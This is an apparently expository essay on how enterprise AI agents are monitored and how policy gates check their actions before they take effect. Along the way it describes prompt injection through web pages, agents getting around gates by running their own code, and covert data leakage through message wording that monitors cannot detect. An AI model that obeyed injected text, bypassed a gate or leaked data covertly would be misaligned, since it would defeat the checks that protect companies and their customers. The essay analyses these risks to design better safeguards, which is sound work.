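# Runtime enforcement for enterprise AI agents, and why DevOps and MLOps monitoring falls short

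## How an enterprise agent acts, and the difference between monitoring and enforcement

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, decides step by step which actions to take in a company's systems to complete a task. It might look up a customer, issue a refund or send an email. Runtime enforcement means deciding, before an action takes effect, whether to allow it, block it, change it or send it to a person for approval. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data about a system to notice problems, without deciding whether a particular action may proceed. Companies have long used monitoring to operate software and, more recently, machine-learning models. Several recent papers argue that monitoring is not enough once a model chooses the actions.

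### One run of the loop

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent asked to "prepare a quarterly report". The agent may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' data from the web, draw charts and email the result.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and it begins when the task arrives as text. The software around the model gives it the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are outside functions such as a database query or an email sender. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to use one of those functions. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which the request contains an identifier, the name of the tool and an input. The report agent's first tool call might name the customer database and ask for every account active in the quarter. Ordinary code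 runs the query and adds the resulting rows to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The model may then query the financial database, ask for more customer data, or write the report. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle of evaluating the prompt, calling tools and receiving results, repeated until the task is done. The ordered steps of a run are its action sequence, which papers also call a path or trajectory.

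Nobody writes down an agent's sequence of steps in advance. The same agent may take different steps on the same task, and Kaptein and colleagues mention seeing anywhere from a handful to thousands.

Results from earlier steps also remain available to the agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, explains that the prompt grows with the conversation. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. Customer records that the report agent read at step 2 can therefore end up in an email it writes at step 40. Instructions hidden in material the agent reads, known as prompt injection, can also affect later steps. A line of text on a competitor's website could change what the report agent does with the customer records.

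Enforcement is possible because the model only writes requests. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own"; other code, either the customer's or Anthropic's, carries out the operation. A company that controls this code can add a check on each request before the code acts on it. A company that rents a finished agent from a vendor may get only the logs, and in that case Kaptein and colleagues accept review after the fact as the only option.

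### What a trace records and leaves out

Engineers follow a run through its trace, a log of timed entries called spans. One span covers the whole invocation of the agent and contains a span for each call to the model or a tool. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, used the open-source tool Langfuse to log its agents. A typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans, and one representative run produced 64. Each span recorded an identifier, a kind, a status, a start time and a duration, plus the input and output unless filtering had removed them.

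Whether inputs and outputs are recorded depends on configuration. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for logs, metrics and traces, defines the fields for a tool call in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The span must name the operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. The standard also recommends including the tool's name and the call's identifier. The call's arguments and result are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. For the span around the whole agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list the agent's name, the model, the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) and the reason the model stopped. The messages are again opt-in. By default, the span includes no instructions, inputs or outputs, because of storage costs, privacy rules and the need to control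 who reads them. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, the standard suggests storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. Both documents have the status "Development", so the details may change.

Under the default settings, the report agent's run might leave a trace like this one (the tool names and numbers are illustrative):

| Step | What the span records | What the span leaves out |
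|---|---|---|
| Query customer records | `query_crm`, 0.8 s, no error | which customers and which fields |
| Query financial records | `query_finance`, 1.1 s, no error | which figures, and whether they were public |
| Fetch competitors' prices | `fetch_page`, 2.3 s, no error | the page's text, with any instructions hidden in it |
| Write the report | model name, 9,400 tokens in, 1,800 out | which earlier results went into the text |
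| Send the email | `send_email`, 0.4 s, no error | the recipient, the attachment, and whether the recipient may have it |

Recording full content would add the customers, the page text and the recipient to the log, but it would not show whether the agent's decisions were justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what justified it. A log of steps shows at best the influence. For example, a complete trace would show that the customer table entered the context before the model wrote the report, but not whether the report needed it.

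Traces are also limited to code that developers have fitted with logging. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes current observability products as focused on this instrumented behaviour, and tracking effects at the operating system level requires separate tracing. If the report agent wrote and ran its own script, the trace might contain only a single "run code" span, with no record of the files the script opened.

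The most important thing monitoring omits is whether the result was right. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run agents in practice, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a reimbursement agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every span completes successfully, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and paid for it. In the second, a patient asks to move an appointment and to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no new slot, but every tool call returns a success code. Both are silent failures, meaning runs that end in a wrong or forbidden result without raising an error.

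### DevOps, MLOps, LLMOps and AgentOps

Companies already had practices for running software when agents arrived. DevOps, the oldest of the four described here, joins the people who plan, write and test software with the people who deploy and monitor it, so that releases are faster and fail less often. MLOps extends DevOps to machine-learning models. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes MLOps as the practices and tools for deploying models, tracking measures such as accuracy, and retraining as the data change. LLMOps adapts MLOps to applications built on large language models. AgentOps, the newest, covers the techniques for operating agents.

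AgentOps tracks different metrics than conventional operations teams do. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts processor use, memory use and network delay in conventional services with tokens consumed, steps per task and tool-call accuracy in agents.

Papers define the scope of AgentOps differently. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) defines it narrowly, calling AgentOps tools "inherently retrospective" because they collect data for later inspection and do not influence the agent while it runs. *The CASE Framework* (2026) treats AgentOps as the descendant of site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services within agreed targets, and describes its tools as organised around traces and spans. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025), by Moshkovich and Zeltyn of IBM Research, defines AgentOps much more broadly. Its six stages run from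 observing behaviour to automated changes at runtime, and the last can rewrite a prompt, replace a tool or update a safeguard without a new deployment. Wang, Pei and colleagues include monitoring, anomaly detection, finding the cause, and repair, and they say the field increasingly tries to intervene before and during execution.

The criticism that AgentOps lacks checks before an action applies only to AgentOps in the narrow sense of traces, alerts and later analysis. If the term also covers such checks, the criticism is false by definition. The narrow sense does seem to fit most current practice, since even Wang, Pei and colleagues, who define the term broadly, call today's practices predominantly post-hoc.

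### Four controls on one email

Suppose the report agent has read customer records and now proposes to email the report to an address outside the company. It has permission to read the records and to send email, and neither action alone is a violation. But the email may be fine if the address belongs to the company's auditor, and may be a data breach if it belongs to a supplier.

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send customer data outside the company without approval." This makes the model less likely to propose an email that breaks the rule, but it cannot stop the email if the model misapplies the instruction or injected text overrides it. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues do not count prompting as enforcement.

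Access permissions enforce limits, since an agent without an email tool cannot send email, whatever its context contains. But as most companies implement them, permissions don't depend on what the agent has already done. The report agent needs both the customer database and the email tool for its work, and access to both is enough to leak the data. If the company removed external email, the auditor would not get the report. Restricting email to approved addresses would block messages to the stranger, but not to an approved supplier who should never see customer records.

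Monitoring happens after the email tool has run. If the full content is recorded, an automated rule could match the customer query to the outside address within seconds and alert someone, who could then suspend the agent and warn the recipient. This is useful, but the email has already left the company. A small experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues shows the same limit. They planted faults in runs of simulated business tasks where some mistakes left a permanent record. Repair after the run raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%. Watching each run and interrupting it at the first confident sign of trouble raised that share to 87.5%. In the remaining failures, the harmful step was already irreversible before the next check.

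Enforcement places a gate between the agent's proposed action and the email tool. The gate checks the proposal against policies, which are rules stating which actions the agent may take under which conditions. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, a policy can depend on the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes, and facts about the company's other agents. One of their policies scores an external message by dividing the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale. If customer records rate 3 out of 4, the report email scores 0.75, but it would score 0 if the agent had read only public material rated 0. The company decides how the gate responds to a score, such as by allowing the email, blocking it, removing the customer table, or holding the message until a person approves it.

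Access permissions and runtime gates both check an action before it happens. A permission uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, while a gate can also use the history and the content. A gate can also require human approval. Relying on approval alone scales badly because reviewers receive more requests than they can read. A reviewer may also see an email without seeing the database query that made it a problem.

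A gate is useful only if every action has to pass through it and its decisions are right often enough. An agent that calls the check voluntarily can also skip it, and an agent that can run its own code may find a way around it. The gate can err by a false block, which stops a permitted action such as the report to the auditor, or by a miss, which lets a forbidden action through. Both errors matter, because a gate that blocks every action has no misses but also prevents the agent from doing any permitted work.

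### The claim, and what could support it

The case for runtime enforcement is that agents break the assumptions behind DevOps and MLOps practices (for example, that behaviour repeats or that failures raise errors), so companies need to check actions before they happen. But even if those assumptions fail, the right response could be better monitoring, tighter permissions, or giving the task to something more predictable than an agent. To justify enforcement, the case must also show that some harmful actions are seriously damaging and hard to reverse, that people or tools notice them too late, and that a gate can tell them apart from permitted actions while keeping the agent useful.

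Kaptein and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, that a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps can only be enforced at runtime. Taken literally, this is too strong, because removing external email also enforces the rule about customer data, although it blocks the auditor's report too. Their argument supports the narrower claim that permissions that ignore history cannot block the harmful sequence while leaving the harmless ones alone. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how often harmful sequences occur or how well a gate would catch them. Its first two authors, Kaptein and Khan, list an affiliation with the company Kyvvu.

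Several kinds of evidence can test the claim that enterprise agents need runtime enforcement because monitoring falls short. Running the same agent many times on the same task measures how much its behaviour varies, and planting faults in runs measures how many of those faults monitors detect. Formal theory can establish which rules any gate could enforce, and working designs show whether engineers can build one that agents do not bypass. Experiments that switch a gate on and off are the most direct test, provided they count false blocks as well as misses. Records from deployed systems can help show whether the failures happen outside the laboratory and how long they go undetected. Surveys and official guidance are weaker evidence because they document what companies do and what authorities ask for, which may or may not work. The claim would be much weaker if monitors caught failures while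 companies could still reverse them, or if gates stopped so much legitimate work that staff turned them off.

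## The assumptions behind DevOps, MLOps, LLMOps and AgentOps, and how agents break them

An operations team cannot inspect everything a system does, so it measures a few things that normally accompany good service. For example, a low count of failed requests normally means customers got what they asked for. Each measurement depends on assumptions about the system, and the case against DevOps and its successors is that agents make some of those assumptions false. Most of the evidence for this consists of arguments and hypothetical examples, which can show that a measurement can miss a failure but not how often it does.

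### DevOps: failed requests and error budgets

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large online services, recommends watching four things: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the service is). A team then sets a target for the service and accepts a fixed amount of failure, the error budget, which *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) defines as 1 minus the target. With a target of 99.9%, a service that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, here 200 failures, requires a written review.

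Suppose an agent behind that service issues 5,000 refunds to the wrong customers in four weeks. The payment system accepts every call and returns a success code, so none of these refunds count against the error budget, even though there are five times as many as it allows.

The budget assumes that the number of errors is close to the number of failures. It also counts all failures equally, which is reasonable for page loads that a user can retry but much less so for payments. The team's main response, stopping releases, works because changes to the software cause most failures (roughly 70% of outages, in Thurgood's example). But an agent's behaviour can change without a release, because its memory grows or the documents it reads change.

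DevOps monitoring is less crude than critics sometimes suggest. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes conventional cloud monitoring as treating a service as healthy if it returns HTTP 200, the web's standard success code. That may be true of many dashboards, but Google counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, and according to its guide, only end-to-end tests can detect such errors. These tests send a request with a known right answer through the whole system. They work well for ordinary software because the same code will handle the real requests.

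The more important gap is in who is responsible for correctness. Google's *Service Level Objectives* says that correctness matters in every system but is "usually not an SRE [site reliability engineering] responsibility to meet". In a conventional refund program, developers write the rule that a refund cannot exceed the price of the order, the program applies it before each payment, and operations staff keep the program running. DevOps teams can leave individual decisions unmonitored because code has already checked them. When an agent decides on the refund, the rule may exist only as a sentence in its prompt, in which case no code checks the decision before the payment is made.

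### MLOps: drift in the inputs

A machine-learning model can become less accurate even though its code runs without errors, because the world no longer resembles its training data. The actual outcomes often arrive late (a bank may wait months to learn which borrowers default), so MLOps teams watch for changes in the inputs as an early warning.

A common measure is the population stability index. An analyst sorts the inputs into groups, records the share expected in each group, e, and the share observed now, a, and adds up over the groups:

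PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

A group adds zero if its share is unchanged. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Suppose a shop's refund requests used to be split evenly between its website and its app, and 60% now come through the website. The website adds 0.1 × ln(1.2), about 0.018, and the app adds −0.1 × ln(0.8), about 0.022. The total is about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, values under 0.1 count as a minor shift, so this one would probably not trigger an alert.

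Input drift is a useful warning only if the model stays the same between releases. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026) argue in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* that agents violate this condition. They say MLOps manages behaviour through versioning, monitoring and rollback, and that this stops working once an agent keeps learning after release. They imagine a customer-support agent, Alice, that learns from thousands of conversations and starts to offer partial refunds outside company policy. The mix of complaints need not have changed, so the drift index could stay at zero. Restoring Alice's original prompt would not remove what the agent has since stored in memory.

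This argument applies only to agents that carry memory from one run to the next, and many don't. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. It coded 40 of the systems (15%) as having persistent memory and 209 (80%) as not adapting. These systems come from research papers, so the shares in companies may differ. If an agent starts each run with an empty memory and a fixed model version, rollback still restores its earlier configuration. For agents with memory, Biswas and colleagues themselves propose saving versions of the memory too, which extends MLOps more than it refutes it.

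A team could also calculate the index on the agent's actions, such as the shares of requests it approves and refuses. That might catch Alice approving more requests over time, but it would still miss errors that leave those shares unchanged. If the agent should approve half of all requests and approves exactly the wrong half, the index is zero even though every decision is wrong.

### LLMOps: scores on single answers

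LLMOps teams manage prompts, fine-tuning and deployment settings. They typically judge quality by having a person or a second model grade the answers to test questions. This is sensible for a chatbot that summarises documents, since the answer is the product. Biswas and colleagues point out that LLMOps treats the model as one component in a managed pipeline, with bounded behaviour and fixed evaluation criteria.

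Most answers in an agent's run become inputs to the next step. If a run has 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole run is right only 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the time. Real agents meet neither condition. They can notice a mistake and retry, which raises the success rate, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which lowers it. A score of 99% on single answers is therefore a poor guide to how often whole runs succeed.

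A grader cannot judge some steps in isolation. For example, "Cancel the old appointment" is a good step only after the clinic has confirmed a new one. A grader who reads only that output cannot tell whether the clinic has done so. Scoring the whole run solves this problem, and AgentOps tools record the data needed to do it.

### AgentOps: traces, and a dispute about the word

Traces of whole runs are an improvement, but someone still has to decide what to look at. *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that a single model call is too small a unit and that a full run takes a lot of effort to examine. Comparing many runs of the same task would be informative, but they are rarely available in production. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists what operators need to know about each decision: the agent's observation, its proposed action, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the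 result. Engineers can record all of this, so the missing piece is instrumentation.

It is harder to say whether AgentOps acts before or after a failure. Papers disagree, partly because some define the term narrowly and others broadly. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) combines both definitions in one history, in which the first generation acts after a failure and the second acts before it. The paper places its own product in the second generation, so its history also promotes that product.

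"Intervention during the run" covers very different things. Wang, Pei and colleagues mainly mean that a tool detects an anomaly, interrupts the agent and returns it to an earlier state. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* gives as its example Adaptive Focus Memory, a system that compresses and reweights the agent's context while it works. Neither approach holds a payment until a check has passed. A buyer would learn more by asking whether the product receives each tool call before the call runs and can refuse it.

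### Non-deterministic behaviour

An agent may take different steps each time it attempts the same task, so a test that passed once may fail later even if nothing has changed. Experiments are needed to measure how much agents vary in practice, but any variation makes a passing test weaker evidence that the next real request will succeed.

Non-determinism alone is a weak argument against existing practice. Disks fail at random and networks lose messages, and teams already use error budgets to manage such failures. *The CASE Framework* describes site reliability engineering as the discipline of running large stochastic systems, and argues that its concepts can be adapted to agents. Mirto and colleagues also note that testing researchers have long dealt with non-determinism in concurrent and distributed software.

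Mirto and colleagues do consider it specific to agents that nobody can list the acceptable action sequences in advance. A lost network message has a few known consequences, and engineers can write a response to each. An agent asked to settle a billing complaint might take many different routes, several of them acceptable, so the tester has no complete description of correct behaviour to compare a run with. Repeating the test a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how often runs differ, but wouldn't show how many were acceptable.

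### Autonomous tool use

Wang, Pei and colleagues present their two invented cases, the appointment cancelled too early and the reimbursed sightseeing tour, as failures of conventional monitoring, but the cases support quite different conclusions.

In the clinic, the agent made two calls in the wrong order, and an ordinary log records that order. An engineer could write a rule, without using a language model, that flags any cancellation without a prior confirmation. The alert might arrive within seconds, but by then another patient may have taken the slot. A better fix is to make the cancellation function reject any request that doesn't include a confirmed new appointment. In a conventional booking program, the developer would have set the order in code, but here the agent chose it, so the rule has to be enforced outside the agent, such as in the cancellation function.

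The reimbursement agent did everything in the right order but made a classification error, which an ordinary model inside a fixed program could also have made. Regular audits of a sample of claims would probably find such errors, and the company can ask the employee for the money back. The error would be hard to catch with a gate, which would have to interpret the receipt better than the agent did. This case therefore gives little support to the argument that companies need enforcement.

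*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that traditional software typically fails in predictable, syntax-driven ways, while an agent may follow a logical plan based on a wrong association, such as confusing a live system with a test system because their names are similar. This overstates the difference, since ordinary programs also compute wrong totals without crashing. But the example does show why tools matter. If a chatbot confuses the two systems, the person reading its answer may catch the mistake, whereas an agent with permission to change infrastructure may alter the live system before anyone reads its output.

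### Reasoning that changes during the run

In conventional operations, engineers trace a fault through a map of which service depends on which. The map is mostly fixed, so a failure in one service has a short list of possible causes. An agent creates its dependencies as it goes, because the result of each step can change its plan.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of a stale memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. An engineer who looks only at step 18 will repair the wrong thing. Standard spans make this mistake easy because they don't include a retrieved record's age or its influence on later steps. Adding the record's age and source to the trace would make such failures much easier to diagnose, and this part of the problem needs only better data.

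It doesn't help with the 14 steps in between, any of which may have used the stale record. A check before each action could stop those steps if it received the record's age. A check that receives only the proposed action would miss the problem, as a monitor does.

Changing plans create another difficulty for enforcement. Biswas and colleagues argue that lists of permitted actions prevent obvious errors but often give no guidance in situations nobody foresaw at design time. Their criticism applies to any gate that relies on policies written in advance. A company can respond by blocking whatever the policies do not cover, though this causes more false blocks.

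### Several agents together

Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a refund workflow in which one agent checks the policy, another calls the payment service and a third verifies the result. In their sample log, the policy agent returns a field named "reason" where the payment service requires "refund reason code", so the refund call fails with an error. Conventional monitoring handles this well because it reports the failure at once, and the log shows the mismatch one step earlier.

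Now suppose the policy agent uses the right field name but fills in the wrong reason. The message has the correct format, every call succeeds, and the payment agent pays out on a false premise. Format checks can confirm that the message is well-formed, but not that the payment agent should rely on its contents.

*The CASE Framework* defines the risk of a group of agents as the sum of each agent's risk alone, a term for each interacting pair, and terms for larger combinations. Tests of single agents measure only the individual risks. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, though many of those pairs may never interact. The formula defines interaction risk but does not measure it, so it cannot show that the interaction terms are large.

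The same paper proposes tracking k, the average number of further failures that one failure triggers. If k is constant and below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − k) failures in total, counting the first, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total grows without limit. Similar cascades already occur in overloaded web services. According to Mirto and colleagues, agents add a further problem because their components communicate in natural language, which has no formal specification and can change in meaning without notice. The assumption that a system will work if its parts pass their tests was never fully reliable, and it is much less justified for groups of agents.

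### Adding measures of correctness

If success codes miss wrong decisions, a team can measure the decisions. *Reimagining Correctness SLOs* (Newman, 2023) shows how to do this within reliability engineering, using a service level objective (SLO), the target behind an error budget. The team sets an ideal rate and a tolerance, and treats a deviation beyond the tolerance in either direction as a failure. For example, a card company might expect to approve a certain share of applications. If approvals jump to 100%, something is wrong, even though every request succeeded.

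Newman acknowledges that one normally cannot measure whether an individual transaction was correct, only whether a large set of them looks right. The method is also slow to detect small deviations. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, his fastest alert fires only when the rate over the past hour is off by more than 28.8 points. A deviation just above 2 points triggers an alert only if it persists in a three-day average. The method is therefore useful for noticing that someone has deleted half of the approval rules, but it does not help with a single refund to the wrong person.

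*The CASE Framework* extends the error budget to decisions. The budget becomes (1 − target) × the number of decisions, and policy breaches and invented actions count against it. With 10,000 refund decisions and a target of 99.5%, the agent may get 50 wrong. But someone has to find those errors. If staff review 200 decisions at random, they should expect to find one error at the target rate. If the true error rate doubles to 1%, there is about a 40% chance they will find no more than one.

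The paper then ties the agent's freedom to the remaining budget, so more decisions go to human review as the budget shrinks. This is a slow form of enforcement because it restricts future actions in response to past errors but doesn't stop the action that caused the error.

Automated graders can read far more runs than staff can. In a small experiment with planted faults, Wang, Pei and colleagues found that anomaly detection on full traces identified all 72 faulty runs and interrupted none of the 24 clean ones. The result is encouraging, although the researchers built the benchmark themselves, and it makes the claim that monitoring can never detect semantic errors hard to defend. Excessive alerts may be a bigger problem in production. Google advises teams to keep alert rules simple, because employees who receive too many alerts start to ignore real ones, and a model that judges whether a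 refund was reasonable is not a simple rule.

### Testing before release

Testing can catch some of these failures before production. Testers could put the scheduling agent in a simulated clinic with no free appointments and see whether it cancels the old appointment before finding a new one. Mirto and colleagues list other methods that still work: component tests for the parts with stable outputs, contract tests where the agent meets outside services, version control for models and tool descriptions, and fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce bad tool responses or bad messages between agents.

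Such testing is still useful when agents are non-deterministic, but it takes more runs. If a failure has probability p in each run, the probability that n runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, the rate in Thurgood's example, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. That may be feasible for one scenario in a simulator.

The conclusion holds only while real tasks resemble the tests. Mirto and colleagues describe how evidence becomes less reliable as memory accumulates, tools change their behaviour and workflows shift, so a claim can become outdated even if the system never fails a test. Only 14 of the 262 papers deal mainly with this problem, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation. Most of the systems in the papers (175) ran in simulated environments, and only 54 ran in real ones.

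The calculation also assumes that real inputs arrive in roughly the same mix as the test inputs. Someone who plants a prompt injection will look for inputs that the tests missed, so three thousand clean runs put no limit on the risk of a successful attack.

### Which assumptions fail

Several assumptions fail in ways that better metrics would not fix. An agent that passes a test once may behave differently the next time. A run can fail even when each answer or each agent scores well separately. If an agent has memory or reads material that changes, its behaviour can change without a new release. Companies also can no longer assume that code has applied the business rules before an action reaches the outside world.

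Better measurement is enough to address other assumptions. A company can check outcomes as well as success codes, track drift in the agent's actions as well as its inputs, include content and the age of records in traces, and version the agent's memory. A company that did all this would have much better monitoring than most critics describe, and it might need nothing more for reversible mistakes such as the sightseeing claim.

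When these practices only measure and respond, they also assume that the company can tolerate a failure and learn from it afterwards. A budget of 1,000 failures makes this assumption explicit. The argument for a gate is that the assumption does not hold for irreversible tools. An agent's unpredictability does not break it. Conventional software could also move money and send confidential files, and developers protected those actions with checks in the program. Once a model chooses the actions, the checks have to be in code that the model cannot skip or rewrite.

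## Formal theory: which rules can be enforced before an action, and at what cost

A check in code needs a rule precise enough to compute, and it must reach a decision before the action runs. For some sensible rules, no code can decide that early. Computer scientists worked out which rules these are for ordinary programs about two decades ago, and recent papers extend their results to agents.

### A policy as a function

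Kaptein and colleagues propose a very general model of such rules. Kyvvu, the company with which two of the authors are affiliated, is building a product on the model, but anyone can check the definitions. Each policy is a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the list of completed steps, each with its type, input and output. s* is the proposed action, including its arguments but not its result, because the action has not run yet. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the company's agents. Some rules need this record, such as a rule that keeps one department's data away from another department's agents. The output is supposed to be the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy.

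For most rules, the gate can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole history at each step. Examples are the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. A rule that requires approval before any outside email returns 1 if the approval is missing and 0 if it is there. Kaptein and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute every decision.

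Access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 otherwise. The report agent may send email, so access control returns 0 for every email it sends, whether the agent has just read the customer table or a press release.

Prompting does not fit the model, because an instruction in the prompt does not evaluate anything. If an instruction reduced the share of runs that propose a leak from 10% to 1% (invented figures), the leaks in that 1% would still go out. The paper's abstract also calls prompting a special case, but its formal section correctly omits that claim.

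### The combined score and the risk budget

Several policies usually apply to the same action, so the model combines their outputs p₁, p₂ and so on into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If three policies return 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for the report email, the score is 1 − (1 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. The company chooses the thresholds at which the gate pauses the run or blocks the action.

Kaptein and colleagues interpret v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. This is right only if the violations are independent. The probability is 0.5 if every email that breaks the second policy also breaks the third, and 0.7 if no email breaks both.

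Duplicated rules make the problem worse. Suppose the legal and security teams each write a rule against sending customer data outside the company, and each rule returns 0.5 for the same email. The second rule raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75, and a third copy would raise it to 0.875, although the email is no riskier. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.64, which might block an action even though every individual score is low. The paper first claims that the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but later lists this growth as an open problem. The first claim is true only in the sense that the score cannot exceed 1.

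*SARC* (2026), another framework for governing agents, suggests a partial remedy and describes the two frameworks as largely complementary. It would sort policies by the kind of decision they lead to, such as a hard limit, a soft limit or an escalation. This could prevent several soft concerns from adding up to a hard block.

The individual scores are often not probabilities either. For example, the policy on leaking data gives the report email 0.75 because customer records rate 3 out of 4 for sensitivity. If this were a probability, three in four such emails would be violations. But the formula ignores the recipient, so the email scores 0.75 whether it goes to the auditor, who is allowed to have the data, or to the supplier, who is not. Adding a fifth level to the top of the scale would lower the same email's score to 0.6. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's current scores only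 indicate severity. Turning them into probabilities would require logs with labelled violations, which do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

This undermines the risk budget, B, which connects single actions to a company-wide limit in the model. The company tries to maximise the total value of its agents' completed tasks while keeping the expected sum of their final violation scores at or below B. A budget of 0.1 is supposed to mean that, on average, 0.1 violating tasks are completing at any moment. One report email with a score of 0.75 would exceed that budget more than sevenfold, but if 0.75 only measures severity, nobody knows how many violations it represents.

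The budget also counts only the score at the last step of a run, a defect that better probabilities would not fix. If the report agent emails customer data to a supplier at step 40 and saves a copy in an internal folder at step 41, the leak policy returns 0 for the last step because saving the file sends nothing outside. If no other policy applies, the run ends with a score of 0 and uses none of the budget. If the gate instead stops the run at step 40, the final score is 0.75 by definition, so the prevented leak counts against the budget.

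Kaptein and colleagues argue that each step's score already reflects the history. That holds for some policies, such as a limit on the number of steps, but not for this one. A better budget would add a violation to the run's record when it happens and keep it there. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) does this with a marker that stays set once a run becomes unsafe.

None of these problems rules out a gate. The decision at step 40 uses the score at step 40, even if the budget changes later. Kaptein and colleagues also expect most policies in practice to be yes-or-no rules. If every policy returns 0 or 1, the combined score is 1 whenever at least one rule forbids the action, and duplicate rules don't change it. The remaining question is which yes-or-no rules a gate can enforce.

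### Rules with a definite point of violation

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information only about the current run up to the present, not about what the program will do next or would have done under other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable.

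His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A two-state machine can enforce it. The machine starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every action. The first read moves it to the state "file read", where it accepts everything except a send. For the report agent, the read could be a query on customer records and the send an outside email.

A single checkpoint with memory can catch a sequence that breaks the rules even though each step complies. Schneider's small machine does this by storing one fact about the past and checking it just before the send. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes such sequences and concludes that enforcement at single checkpoints is "structurally insufficient", which is correct only for checkpoints without memory.

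Even a monitor that remembers an agent's past actions cannot enforce every rule. For example, a company might require that its emails reveal nothing about its customers. An agent that knows whether a customer has defaulted could write "see you Tuesday" if so and "see you Thursday" if not. A monitor that checks the Tuesday email finds nothing wrong, because the email reveals the default only by differing from the one the agent would have sent if the customer had not defaulted. Schneider calls such rules information flow policies, and a mechanism that observes single runs cannot enforce this one exactly.

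The company can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no outside email after the agent has read customer records. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless outside email that follows. Schneider notes that tightening a rule never breaks a safety property, even in the extreme case of a rule that forbids everything.

The theory also assumes that the machine's definition of a send is complete. If an agent can put customer data into a calendar invitation, a comment on a shared document or the address of a web page it requests, each of these must count as a send. Schneider warned in 2000 that some ways to send a message may be buried deep inside a system. An agent with many tools probably has more of these hidden ways to send data than the programs he had in mind.

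### When actions cannot be taken back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) makes explicit two conditions for enforcing a rule well. A monitor is sound if every run it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule. Both conditions are needed, because a monitor can usually be sound just by blocking everything, and can be transparent just by allowing everything.

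They then showed that some monitors can enforce more than safety properties. Their "edit automata" can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened, and release it later. Databases similarly make a transaction's changes visible only once the whole group is valid. An edit automaton can therefore enforce rules such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the confirmation comes and then releasing both.

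The method works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply. Many of the actions that make enterprise agents useful cannot be delayed either, since agents write to customers, pay suppliers and call outside services whose answers they need for the next step.

Ray's theorem covers gates that must decide whether to allow an irreversible action before it happens and cannot hold the action for later. Such a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the facts and memory available to it, whether a run is still acceptable. The theorem excludes rules that no run could satisfy. Ray takes much of the mathematics from earlier work, including Schneider's and Ligatti's, and adapts it to irreversible actions with unlimited possible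 arguments.

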